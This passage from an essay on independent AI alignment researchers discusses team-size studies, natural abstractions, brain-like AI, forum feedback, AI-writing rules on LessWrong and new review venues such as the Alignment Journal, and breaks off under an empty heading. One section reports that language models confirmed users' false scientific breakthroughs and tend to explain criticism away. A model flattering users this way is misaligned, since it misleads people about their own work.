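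Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to find out which choices produced the disagreement. They ran 320 statistical models covering the options that the two sides had used, and 69% showed a significant negative effect of team size. They then kept the 60 models they could defend, all of which compared authors with themselves and controlled for citation counts. Of these, 58 showed significantly less disruption in larger teams. But the average effect was tiny, with a team of seven scoring about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two. The gap between a median author and one at the 90th percentile was about six times as large.

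Huang and Xie reopened the argument in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They pointed out that large teams write longer reference lists, which lowers D mechanically because a later paper is then more likely to cite at least one item on the list. When they randomly deleted references from team papers until the lists were as long as those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size. It also rose on a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results.

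Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), the last of whom led the original study, replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their main example is a 1995 paper that extended another group's discovery of a new state of matter from rubidium to sodium. The paper scores −0.55 on the old index, as one would expect for work that builds on a predecessor, but +0.61 on the new one. They traced the difference to obscure references, which almost always produce high scores on the new index and can outweigh the few that matter. They also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, those by larger teams were still more likely to fall in the bottom 5% on the old index. This is evidence that large teams produce more work that builds strongly on earlier research, but it doesn't directly show that small teams produce more work that breaks with it.

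This research should give a theorist little encouragement. Even the sign of the effect depends on how one counts, and the most careful estimate in favour of small teams is very small. The research also concerns the number of people who write a paper, not whether they have an employer. A professor can write alone, and Demski wrote with coauthors while living on grants. The 2017 version found its only consistent exceptions in fields such as computing that publish mainly at conferences. Its journal data didn't cover conference papers and wouldn't cover forum posts either. An index of displacement also makes most sense where there is an established body of work to displace.

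In the 2017 version, Wu and colleagues found that among articles from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggested that reviewers might be conservative, that applicants might anticipate this, or that a team might feel bound by the plan it had submitted. If the last explanation is right, part of the apparent benefit of working in a small group comes from not having promised anyone a result. Independents who live from one grant to the next lack that freedom, although a one-day application to the LTFF presumably binds people less than a proposal to a government agency.

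James Evans, who co-wrote the study, said in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders should behave more like venture capitalists than big banks and back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". Small grants to individuals keep the efforts small, but Refine's experience suggests that keeping them largely disconnected is much harder.

### Two ideas that others took up

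The best evidence that independents can be original is the original work a few of them have done. Wentworth and Byrnes are the clearest cases, and readers can trace their ideas from the first posts to their use by other people.

#### Natural abstractions

Wentworth published a sequence of posts on abstraction in 2020, within about a year of his first grant. He then announced a project in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021). The hypothesis starts from the observation that very little of the detail in one part of the world matters far away. To predict what a distant gas will do, it helps to know its temperature, but not where each molecule is. Wentworth proposed that summaries like temperature are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones. If so, an AI system would probably already have many human concepts, and telling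 it what people want would be much easier. The project's ultimate goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could pick out the abstractions in any environment.

The podcast AXRP interviewed John Wentworth about natural abstractions in 2022 (*Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*). In early 2023, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan wrote *Natural Abstractions*, which restated his claims, formally proved several of his results, and criticised the programme's progress and methods. They worried that nobody had yet run a major experiment, nearly two years after a project announcement with "testing" in its title.

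*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, September 2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one mind's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given that variable. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if either X₁ or X₂ alone is also enough to work out its value. Temperature is an example. Two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so you can work it out from either chunk, and once you know it, the details of one chunk give you no more information about the other.

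By the theorem, Bob's variable then determines Alice's. X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's variable, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, and Alice's concept will translate in both cases only if each of them reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell show that these results still hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately, which matters because exact cases are rare.

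The theorem is an advance on the 2020 posts, and its proof is short. Finding the right definitions was harder and took five years. The original hypothesis is still open, though. Natural latents don't exist for every pair of observables, and we don't yet know whether AI systems learn the ones that do exist.

Few people have taken up the idea. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of the field, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on it. The entry names Eisenstat, among others, who developed a related theory of concepts called condensation, and lists a post by Demski about that theory. Both belonged to MIRI's old team. The entry also lists a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues arguing that different neural networks converge on similar representations, which Wentworth and Lorell cite as evidence for convergence. The listing doesn't show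 that Huh's group got the idea from Wentworth. If they arrived at it separately, that would support the hypothesis but not the claim that only an outsider could have thought of it.

#### Brain-like AI

Byrnes, a physicist by training, took up alignment as a hobby in 2019 while he had a full-time job and children. By his own account, his first original ideas were bad. He then had better ones, blogged about them for about a year, and applied to the LTFF. It rejected him but explained what was missing. Someone passed the application on, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later.

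Byrnes's main idea is that the brain has two parts. A learning subsystem, which he estimates at 96% of the brain, starts with almost no useful knowledge and learns during a person's life. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and sends the rewards that determine what the person learns to want. If engineers ever build AI the same way, they will have to write the reward signals themselves, so Byrnes wants to know which signals make people kind. He set this out in a series of 15 posts in 2022.

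The idea has spread further than natural abstractions have. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a long survey of what neuroscience could offer to AI safety, has a subsection on it. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone based his Asterisk essay *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* on it. He cites supporting findings, such as the disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the parts of the mouse brain that Byrnes assigns to steering, but warns that the theory is far from validated in its details. When Marblestone appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a popular interview show, in December 2025, the programme notes listed Byrnes's series as a reference for the whole episode.

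Marblestone isn't an entirely impartial judge, since Byrnes (2025) thanks him in *My AGI safety research* as a collaborator who reads drafts. It is still impressive that a hobbyist's blog posts reached working neuroscientists within a few years. Byrnes has made slower progress on alignment itself. He says his neuroscience work in 2024 was like zipping down a street, while trying to apply it to alignment in 2025 was like wading through waist-deep mud. He has two general plans for making a brain-like AI safe and thinks both have severe, perhaps insoluble, problems.

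#### What the successes leave out

This account includes Wentworth and Byrnes because they succeeded, so their histories can't be used to estimate how often independence works. That would require a list of everyone who got a grant to pursue their own agenda, including the people whose agendas went nowhere and who then took jobs. No such list seems to exist. Not all five of the researchers Shimi treats as models of originality were independent, since Christiano and Hubinger spent much of their time in those years working for OpenAI and MIRI.

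Wentworth and Byrnes also had steadier funding than most people on short grants. The LTFF funded Wentworth repeatedly. The Astera Institute, a private research foundation, has paid for Byrnes's research since August 2022, so he has spent more than three years on the same agenda with one funder. Both ideas started with little or no money and then took years of steady funding to develop. This is a better argument for small first grants and longer later ones than for living on six-month grants indefinitely.

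### Speed

An independent saves very little time on a finished paper compared with a university theorist who posts preprints. Independents can publish on the day they finish writing, while a journal may take months to review a paper, but academics can also post their work before it is reviewed. The 2017 version of the study of team size was freely available for some 17 months before Nature published the final one. In this October's dispute over the disruption index, the two sides posted a claim and a detailed rebuttal in a single month without using a forum.

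The forum's main advantage is that researchers can post unfinished work there, such as a conjecture, a failed attempt or half a definition, that wouldn't make a respectable preprint. Wentworth defended this way of working when Jenner, Lang and Chan complained that he wasn't precise enough. He replied that he was trying to find the right pieces quickly and would worry about a defensible proof once he had all of them. Formalising too early, he argued, would only have given him rigorous versions of the wrong definitions. He conceded that the case of finite systems had turned out harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts.

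Independents can also change direction quickly. Byrnes finished a long project on social instincts at the end of 2024, felt that neuroscience was yielding diminishing returns, and switched to alignment. He later began a piece on worlds with several competing AI systems, got confused, decided the question was probably moot, and dropped it. An employee might have needed a manager's agreement for each of these decisions. The drawback is that nobody was there to object if a decision was bad.

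Publishing quickly on a forum can also slow an idea's spread among academics. Several people told Byrnes that they wanted to cite his series of 15 posts but couldn't or wouldn't put forum posts in a bibliography. About three years after writing the series, he had it converted into a 200-page document and put it on a preprint server.

None of these advantages speeds up the thinking itself. The natural abstractions work took five years to get from the first sequence to the translation theorem, and almost none of that time was spent on review.

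### What AI changes

AI systems may speed up the thinking, at least when the problem is precise. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A theorist running a single agent day and night would need about a century to match those 880,000 hours of work. A $40,000 grant would let a theorist rent several agents at once, but not thousands.

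An independent would therefore be unwise to choose a problem that already has a precise mathematical statement and that a laboratory might want to solve. Agent foundations has few such problems. The Navier–Stokes problem had an official formulation and agreed criteria for an answer. The tiling problem has no agreed formulation, and most of the work on natural abstractions went into finding one. If machines make proofs easy to produce, good definitions will matter more, and Wentworth always thought independents should work on those.

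Faster proofs should help with definitions too. Theorists usually test a definition by proving what follows from it, and they may spend months doing this before they reach an absurd consequence. A strong AI model might find that consequence in an afternoon. That could make ambitious problems much less risky for someone who has to report progress after four months.

It is unclear how many independents already work like this. At the end of 2025, Byrnes was showing nearly all his drafts to language models to catch mistakes and jargon, and found most of their advice bad. He didn't use them to think through new research, and guessed that he used them less than most people in his field. Models have improved a lot since then, so his experience is a poor guide to what they can do now. If the speed-up depends on running many agents for a long time, it will favour organisations with computing budgets,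 such as Resolution, over people who work alone.

Models also put originality at risk. Independents are supposed to be valuable because they think differently from one another, but many will use the same two or three models. If they ask those models which directions look promising, they may well get similar answers, and Shimi's obvious direction will become even more crowded. Researchers who bring their own idea from an unusual background and use the model only to work out its consequences should be less affected.

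The Navier–Stokes result also led to a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Whoever is right, a theorist who posts a promising definition on a public forum now makes it available to anyone who can run 10,000 agents. This may be good for alignment, since the problem gets solved sooner, but it is less good for the theorist, who has to show what they did with their last grant to get the next one.

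## Getting feedback while working alone

An independent theorist who posts a promising definition in public is more likely to get no reply than to have a rival use it first. In a university department or a research organisation, a colleague would have heard about the definition weeks before its author wrote it up. That colleague can object while the idea is still easy to change, and may remember that someone proved the same lemma decades ago. They ask how the draft is going, which gives the author a reason to finish it. Over months, their interest or boredom also gives the author a sense of which questions matter. Independent researchers have to get all this elsewhere, usually from several sources.

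### Substitutes for the corridor

Forum comments are the most obvious substitute for feedback from colleagues, since anyone can read a post and many people can answer it. Established researchers often prefer to send drafts privately. Shimi, who later ran Refine, wrote that he always got some useful comments when he shared a Google Doc with people he knew.

Private messages can be faster still. In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a 2019 discussion of why researchers avoided the two forums, Rohin Shah recalled moving a technical disagreement with another researcher from public comments to a private chat. He estimated that the two of them reached a shared understanding about five times faster, mainly because replies came at once but also because only one other person had to understand him. But the chat was nearly useless to anyone else, and Shah doubted that he would understand it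 himself two months later, though he did post a summary.

Some independents meet on regular calls, such as one group's weekly Alignment Research Coffee Time, where people described their recent work. Smaller groups can go deeper, as Demski's weekly meetings with his former mentees did. Regular meetings with coauthors also give everyone a reason to have something ready.

A desk in a shared office comes closest to replacing the informal feedback that colleagues give each other in an organisation, but it only helps people who live near such an office. Byrnes looked for funding to work independently because he couldn't join an organisation without moving to another city, so a shared office in that city wouldn't have helped him either.

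All of these except the forum depend on knowing somebody, so newcomers rely most on the forum, where they are also the least likely to get an answer.

### Why good posts get no comments

Posts from the Alignment Forum's first three years averaged about 4.5 comments each. That average may overstate the feedback a typical post received, since it presumably includes authors' replies to their own readers and can hide many posts with no comments. Nobody seems to have published the full distribution.

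*Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* comes closest to a survey. Its author went through about 200 Alignment Forum posts, looking for original research that was more than two weeks old and had at least 20 points from readers' votes, but no comments or links from other people on the forum. Some of the posts found may have had comments on LessWrong, and others may have been clear enough to need none.

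The case that prompted the search is more telling. On one of the weekly calls, Vanessa Kosoy mentioned a long post that she and a coauthor had written on infra-Bayesian physicalism. It proposed a formal theory of naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that the agent itself is part of. The problem had been open for years, Kosoy was one of the field's best-known theorists, and after more than five weeks nobody had commented. One reader explained that he had really wanted to look into the post, but put it off because of the dense new notation and then forgot about it. (He also had a new baby and a paper to revise.)

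Shimi wrote that he got no feedback "99% of the time", which is surely a figure of speech, but he had a good explanation. People give careful feedback when they feel obliged to. Someone who receives a colleague's document accepts a small social duty, and a journal referee accepts a professional one, but a forum reader owes the author nothing. Shimi said this applied to him too. The week he wrote, he had spent a couple of hours commenting on a fellow researcher's 25-page technical draft, but he hadn't left decent feedback on the forum for quite some time.

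Publishing also made it harder for him to ask for feedback. The people whose opinion he wanted already read the forum, so asking them after publication felt like complaining that they hadn't commented. He couldn't tell whether they had found the post dull, planned to reply later, or never opened it. So he decided to collect all the private feedback he could before posting, although he would have preferred to use the forum. He felt bad about this because newcomers couldn't do the same. When he announced Refine, he wrote that even established researchers got little feedback on the forum and that newcomers got almost none.

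An experienced independent researcher gave similar advice in the comments under Wentworth's guide. He wrote that the forum might welcome every new idea, or it might be where people who like particular problems and styles of research meet one another. He added that good new ideas might get little response there, and told readers not to tie their self-worth to it.

Experienced readers have sensible reasons to stay silent. It takes them seconds to skip a post that looks unpromising. To explain what is wrong with it, they have to find the exact fault, describe it in terms both the author and strangers can follow, and perhaps defend their criticism in a long exchange. Shah, who often gives authors private feedback, guessed that giving it publicly would be perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard.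 The readers best able to find faults also tend to be the busiest.

*Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* describes a retreat where the vast majority of the alignment researchers present posted and commented little or not at all on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some respondents found writing slower than talking, or worried that a hasty comment would make them look bad. Shah was put off mainly because the audience shared assumptions he didn't hold, including a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on exact precision. He classed all of the last 20 or so posts, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, as coming from that viewpoint.

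In 2019 this should have made the forum a friendly place for agent foundations, and Kosoy's later post suited those tastes well. But even a sympathetic reader needs days to work through the proofs. The field has no agreed framework, so other readers may reject the starting point and have no reason to check the proofs at all. One participant in the 2019 discussion described getting criticism that felt like "this is just not the conversation I want to be having", as when someone asks about a shade of green and is told that green doesn't exist.

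Forum rules have sometimes hindered feedback too. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes how, in 2021, a coauthor of a large set of paper summaries couldn't reply to comments on his own post. The forum later changed its rule on non-members.

Shimi proposed a plan for formal peer review and a less ambitious one in which any author could ask for comments. A group of working researchers would volunteer to answer these requests at a fixed rate, perhaps one a week, starting with posts that had no feedback and authors who had nobody to ask. This would have recreated some of the obligation that makes sharing private drafts effective. Others suggested encouraging people to leave quick comments, even ones they feared were bad, or adding a tag for posts that need discussion. A tag helps people find neglected posts but doesn't make anyone responsible for reading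 them.

### How long an error can last

Shimi's own work provides a small example of feedback arriving in time. He wrote a post with two main ideas about how to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. The first was to measure how far the system's behaviour is from the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) that pursue the goal as strongly as possible. The second was to find that set using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. The reward would correspond to the goal, and the set would be the policies that training produces with enough resources.

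Within a month, several people had pointed out problems with the second idea. Shimi kept the first and conceded that the second didn't work as well. That left him with the clearer question of how to define the set of maximally goal-directed policies. A colleague might have got him to that question in an afternoon, but feedback within a month can still save most of a grant.

Researchers working alone can take longer to learn that they are repeating earlier work. The critic of natural abstractions learned of the earlier, similar post only at the end of the work, though anyone who remembered it could have mentioned it on the first day.

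Kosoy's five weeks are harder to interpret, because silence looks the same whether a proof is right or wrong. An author can learn little from it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new proof has a 30% chance of containing a serious error and five qualified people open the post. If there is an error, each has a 20% chance of noticing it, and anyone who notices has a 30% chance of reporting it. The author then has about a 27% chance of hearing about a real error, so after hearing nothing they should lower their estimated chance of an error only from 30% to about 24%.

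Suppose the author sends the draft to two people who agree to read it carefully, and each has a 60% chance of finding and reporting an error if there is one. If both find nothing, the estimated chance that the draft contains an error falls to about 6%. This is much stronger evidence that the draft is sound than hearing no objections from five casual readers, and a post with many upvotes may have had only casual readers.

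The delay matters most on a short grant. If someone catches a false step in the third week of a six-month grant, the theorist loses a few days, but by the fifth month the theorist may already have used the result in a renewal application.

### What happened to scientists who lost their colleagues

It is difficult to test whether good colleagues make researchers more productive. Good scientists tend to work in the same places, so a strong department may simply have hired people who would have done well anywhere. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) avoids this problem by studying the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities, which began in 1933. By the end of 1934, 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians had lost their posts. Some departments lost many people and others lost none, for reasons unrelated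 to the productivity of those who stayed.

Waldinger collected records of all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians teaching at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938, along with their publications and citations in leading journals. He compared scientists who had lost colleagues with those who hadn't. He found no evidence that the quality of people's departmental colleagues affected their output, though most researchers believe it does. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues with the same specialism, such as other theoretical physicists. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012), reports that even very high-quality scientists didn't affect the productivity of those around them.

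Losing a coauthor of average quality, however, reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to the 2009 version of Waldinger's paper. Productivity didn't fall for scientists who hadn't written anything with the dismissed coauthor in the previous four years. Waldinger couldn't test this in mathematics because mathematicians wrote too few joint papers. Many coauthors worked at different universities, and scientists of the time exchanged letters with distant colleagues very frequently.

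This is encouraging for independent researchers who already have collaborators. If active coauthors matter more than office neighbors, Demski lost less by leaving MIRI's offices than he would have if his coauthors had stopped working with him.

The evidence on beginners is much less comforting. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the same dismissals to study doctoral students in mathematics. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality made students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal, and the effects lasted into their later careers. To connect the two results, Waldinger argues in another version of *Peer Effects in Science* that local departments matter most to young researchers who don't yet belong to a professional network outside their university. Most new independent researchers have neither a professional network nor a department.

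The null result is also compatible with lasting damage to the departments. In an interview with Clarivate, a research-data company, Waldinger said that the dismissals effectively killed departments, even in the very long run. A department can decline because it loses its best people and fails to replace them, even if those who stay work about as well as before.

This evidence applies only loosely to someone working alone at home. Waldinger compared scientists with better and worse colleagues. Everyone in the study who stayed still had a department of some kind, so his data include nobody who had to work without colleagues. Physicists and chemists in the 1930s could also learn from established journals which results counted. Alignment theorists have to get that judgement from other people, so working alone probably harms their research more.

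### The case for being left alone

Some people would say the lack of feedback is part of the appeal of working alone. A colleague's early objection, or even just their boredom, can make a researcher drop an idea that needed another month. One researcher in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* stayed away from the forum partly because its voting system affected his motivation and his taste in research, and he didn't want to drift towards the average taste of LessWrong. He thought the field gained more from people who tried to find their own way into alignment than from people who followed what was popular there.

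Another participant, who described himself as basically thinking alone, defended the slowness of writing because it gives the writer a long time to check that an idea isn't stupid. In conversation, he said, it is easy to convince other people and yourself while still being confused. He said he would still value more comments.

The argument for working alone is strongest at the beginning of a project, when the researcher is choosing a direction. It is much weaker once there is a proof, because an unnoticed error does not make the work more original. A theorist can get most of the benefit of solitude by ignoring the forum's general opinion and asking two or three people to check specific steps. The best-known independents seem to work roughly this way. Wentworth wrote his translation theorem with a coauthor, and Byrnes has a neuroscientist who reads his drafts. Working alone is much less useful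 to researchers who have nobody to read a draft when it is ready.

### Language models as sounding boards

Since about 2023, any independent researcher has been able to get feedback on a draft from a language model. The model responds within seconds, has been trained on more of the literature than any colleague has read, and can review the same lemma repeatedly. It can provide early objections and pointers to known results, the two kinds of feedback that independents most often get too late.

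Some people use language models to avoid publishing bad posts on LessWrong. In the comments under the site's first policy on AI writing, one user described asking GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, how a more practically minded alignment researcher might respond to his draft. The draft improved a lot, and he never published it. He planned to do this much more often, and suggested that the site give newcomers a standard prompt so that they could get criticism without posting.

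The references a model suggests need checking. In research described in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), De Vaan and his colleagues found that papers written with a model's help cited a more diverse range of work, including more books, but they couldn't tell whether the citations were appropriate. In a separate study of specialised legal research tools, between 17% and 33% of answers contained false information or cited a real source for something it didn't support. Models have improved since then, and a theorist can usually check in a few minutes whether a cited theorem exists and applies to their case.

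A model's agreement is harder to check. By September 2025, enough people had come to believe in a false discovery after long conversations with a model that the LessWrong user eggsyntax wrote a guide for them. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists the typical signs. A model has confirmed the breakthrough, either in a conversation of more than eight turns or with its memory of the user switched on. The person hasn't published peer-reviewed work in the area. The idea is often in mathematics, physics, AI or consciousness, combines several fields and uses new terminology. The experts the person wrote to haven't answered.

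Most of these signs also fit a good independent theorist. Wentworth, for example, combines several fields. New definitions need new terms, and experts often don't respond to good work either. Matching the list is a reason to check, but isn't enough to determine which group someone belongs to.

eggsyntax therefore recommends a test. Give the work to a strong model in a fresh account with no memory of earlier conversations, don't say that it is your own, and ask for a careful critique, including whether the mathematics is right. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. If it is critical, don't take it back to the first model, which will probably explain the criticism away.

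The next step is to state a testable hypothesis and run an experiment, which leaves theorists without guidance. In a footnote, eggsyntax concedes that this step doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics, which probably needs feedback from a different source. A current model can find a gap in a proof far more reliably than the models of 2025 could, but a theorist working on the tiling problem also needs to know whether a definition captures what people mean by trust, and no calculation can settle that. A theorist who has spent forty turns defending a definition has also shown the model which answer they hope for. Starting a fresh conversation removes that hint, but the model's answers about which questions matter will still draw largely on what other people have already written.

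### LessWrong's rules on AI-written posts

The same tools have made human readers harder to reach, because the forums now receive a great deal of machine-written text. In March 2025, LessWrong told established users that they could use AI as a writing assistant if they added significant value, spent at least a minute on every 50 words and vouched for everything in the result. It did not allow first-time writers to use any AI text.

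In early 2026 the LessWrong team replaced its rules on AI-generated text for established users. It admitted that it had enforced the old rules mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on everyone else. Authors must now put "LLM output" in a labelled block. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person revised it, and text that a person wrote but a model substantially edited. It excludes code, human writing that a model only lightly edited, and human writing that presents facts or arguments developed with a model's help. A theorist may therefore use a model as a sounding board for months and write up the result without a label. Software scans posts, including those by established users, and rejects any that score above a threshold for unlabelled AI text.

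The moderators' reason was that readers want to know what the author thinks. If a reader asks why an author is so confident about a claim, "a model wrote that sentence, and I'm not that confident" is a poor answer. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, objected that he dictates rough drafts and has a model turn them into prose, and that labels on his widely read posts would have made readers dismiss them. The moderators replied that his posts were fine. But when he suggested that authors could declare that they stood behind every word, Habryka said he didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and that even some highly rated users had got it wrong.

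The Effective Altruism Forum chose a more lenient rule. Its software scans every post and labels it with the amount of AI writing it contains, and authors no longer have to disclose anything themselves (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*).

LessWrong's rules protect the attention that independents depend on, and they probably help newcomers who write their own posts. They are harder on people who think well but write poor English, since a model's rewrite of their draft would count as LLM output. The rules also can't remove the suspicion that unknown authors with unusual theories now face. One person who read eggsyntax's guide recognised almost every sign in a project they were working on, and felt crushed. They believed the model had only helped to organise their reasoning, but they couldn't be sure. The experts they wrote to didn't reply, and they didn't want to post the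 ideas publicly in case the ideas were good. So they decided to prepare the work for peer review, because a reviewer would be obliged to read it.

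## Checking results without peer review

In peer review, an editor picks experts to assess a manuscript before a journal or conference certifies it. The author gets readers who have agreed to read the work, look for errors, and make the author compare it with previous research. Acceptance directs other readers to the paper and gives outsiders who can't judge the mathematics a sign that somebody competent has looked at it.

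Academic review often does these jobs badly. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists failings that include missed major errors, low agreement between reviewers, long delays and resistance to unorthodox findings. Theory has an extra problem because proofs are long. The *Submission instructions* for Algorithmic Learning Theory, an academic conference, require authors to include every proof but allow reviewers to stop reading after the first 12 pages. A theorem can therefore pass review without any reviewer reading its proof.

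### What votes and comments supply

Comments on the Alignment Forum can catch errors within hours, and anyone who knows the subject can join in, including people an editor wouldn't have thought to ask. But the forum is much worse at covering every paper. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal started partly out of frustration with the forum, think that online papers often get no deep expert review unless they are among the most popular. Votes are weaker evidence than comments, since readers can upvote a post for its question or its clear writing without checking the algebra.

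Forum authors don't have to compare their work with earlier research. A commenter may point out a precedent, but the author can ignore it, whereas a referee can hold up a paper until its author has dealt with the precedent.

Votes are best at directing attention. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which its author adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, has 416 points on LessWrong, a separate score of 137 on the Alignment Forum, and 100 comments. A newcomer can see from the scores that many people thought it worth reading, but not which of its arguments anybody checked. The acknowledgements are more informative about checking, because the author thanks 19 people there for discussions, comments and feedback, but few independent researchers could assemble such a list.

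The forum is worst at showing outsiders that work is good. A hiring committee or a mathematician in another field won't know what a score of 137 means. Forum membership is hard to get, but it impresses only people who already know that.

### Reviewing posts a year later

LessWrong also has a yearly review. Each December, users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote on which have held up. A prediction market gave evhub's essay a 25% chance of reaching the top fifty for 2025, despite its high score.

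Reviewing posts a year later gives hype time to fade, and few journals reassess their papers this way. Reviewers can report that an idea led nowhere or that someone has since found a mistake in it. But they choose what to review, so a dense mathematical post that nobody commented on the first time will probably be passed over again. The vote also measures a post's lasting value to the site's readers, which can be high even if the post contains a false lemma. The result comes one to two years after the post, which is too late for a theorist on six-month grants, who will have applied for at least two renewals by then.

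Shimi tried something closer to journal review in 2021. He and two colleagues, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, picked a few forum posts, including one of Demski's research agendas, and reviewed them as thoroughly as a referee would. They wanted to know, among other things, whether alignment researchers could usefully review work from distant parts of such a scattered field. The project produced only a few reviews. Others have suggested paying for good reviews on LessWrong itself, to avoid splitting readers' attention with a separate journal. One researcher had helped with an attempt to rebuild OpenReview, the website many machine-learning conferences use, along more open lines, but the design became too complicated for the engineering time available.

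These efforts all relied on people whose main work was something else, and the first attempt at a journal had the same difficulty.

### The Proceedings of ILIAD

About 120 people attended the ILIAD conference in Berkeley in August and September 2024. The organisers decided to publish a journal of its papers, though several people had warned them that it would be an enormous amount of work. *Proceedings of ILIAD* is their account of the first issue, which contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. They thought it should have taken two months at most.

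The editors asked each author who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. If one author in five can check a particular proof, two randomly chosen reviewers will include at least one such person only 36% of the time. The editors also found it hard to apply a consistent standard, and the work was a burden because it wasn't anyone's first priority. They were still satisfied overall. They had mainly worried that too few people would submit, but enough did. They judged the general quality to be good, although outsiders have to rely on their judgment for that.

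For the second issue, tied to a conference in August 2025, they planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an unusually good one, whether or not it was favourable. Submissions would be public during review, and anyone could send an unsolicited review and get paid if the editor found it useful. Authors could submit in the forum's text format and could publish the same work elsewhere before or afterwards.

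The most original change was the reviewer abstract. The editors offered one reviewer of each accepted paper another $100 to write the summary that reviewer would have wanted before reading the paper, including caveats and a comparison with earlier work. Under confidential review, the public normally learns only that the venue accepted the paper, and what the reviewers learned stays private.

The three examples that the Alignment Journal later reprinted are impressive. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson had proved that, under certain conditions, very wide neural networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs. Their abstract presents the result and its possible uses. The reviewer abstract adds that it is a fairly straightforward extension of known results, though still useful. A reader from outside the field would struggle to work that out alone, and authors seldom volunteer it.

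Each paper cost about $850 in payments. Very few authors and reviewers quarrelled over the wording, though the organisers had expected them to. The first reports came in promptly, but replies after the conference were slow, perhaps because the deadline had passed or because the payments covered only the first report.

### The Alignment Journal

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are leading the effort, with ILIAD's help, to turn this experiment into a permanent journal called the Alignment Journal. Its senior editorial board of eight decides what to publish. The board includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, and Vanessa Kosoy, whose long post on infra-Bayesian physicalism went five weeks without a comment. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, don't normally handle papers. None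 of the eight editors appears to be an independent researcher, though Kosoy, who works at the tiny nonprofit CORAL, comes closest.

The journal has three main criteria:

- **Correctness.** Readers should have good reason to believe the claims. Proofs must be true, and serious caveats must be prominent, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve our principled understanding of intelligent systems. It doesn't have to be new in the strict sense, so a good synthesis can qualify.
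- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

A paper's main claim should also matter even if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The editors' examples include a theorem, a formal framework and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The subjects they especially welcome include agent foundations and decision theory.

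They also want more negative results, such as impossibility theorems, refutations of published work, and attempts at formalisation "that failed for an articulable reason". This could help independents more than anything else in the policy, because a theorist whose promising definition failed could show a funder a published paper explaining why. The paper would also save the next person from trying the same definition.

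The Alignment Journal also plans much higher pay for reviewers. It proposed a starting rate of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, one week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders expected to spend about $3,000 a paper, which they considered reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. An independent researcher who reviewed one paper a month at these rates would make $7,200 to $18,000 a year, a useful addition to a small grant. So far, though, the journal has far too few papers to offer many people that much work.

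Submissions opened on schedule. The editors first invited selected authors, and on 22 October 2026 MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. At the time, the journal's homepage listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total but had only three, and two of the papers had none, even though the journal pays reviewers. It is therefore too early to say how fast or strict the journal will be, or whether a university would count a paper in it towards a job.

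### How well it serves independents

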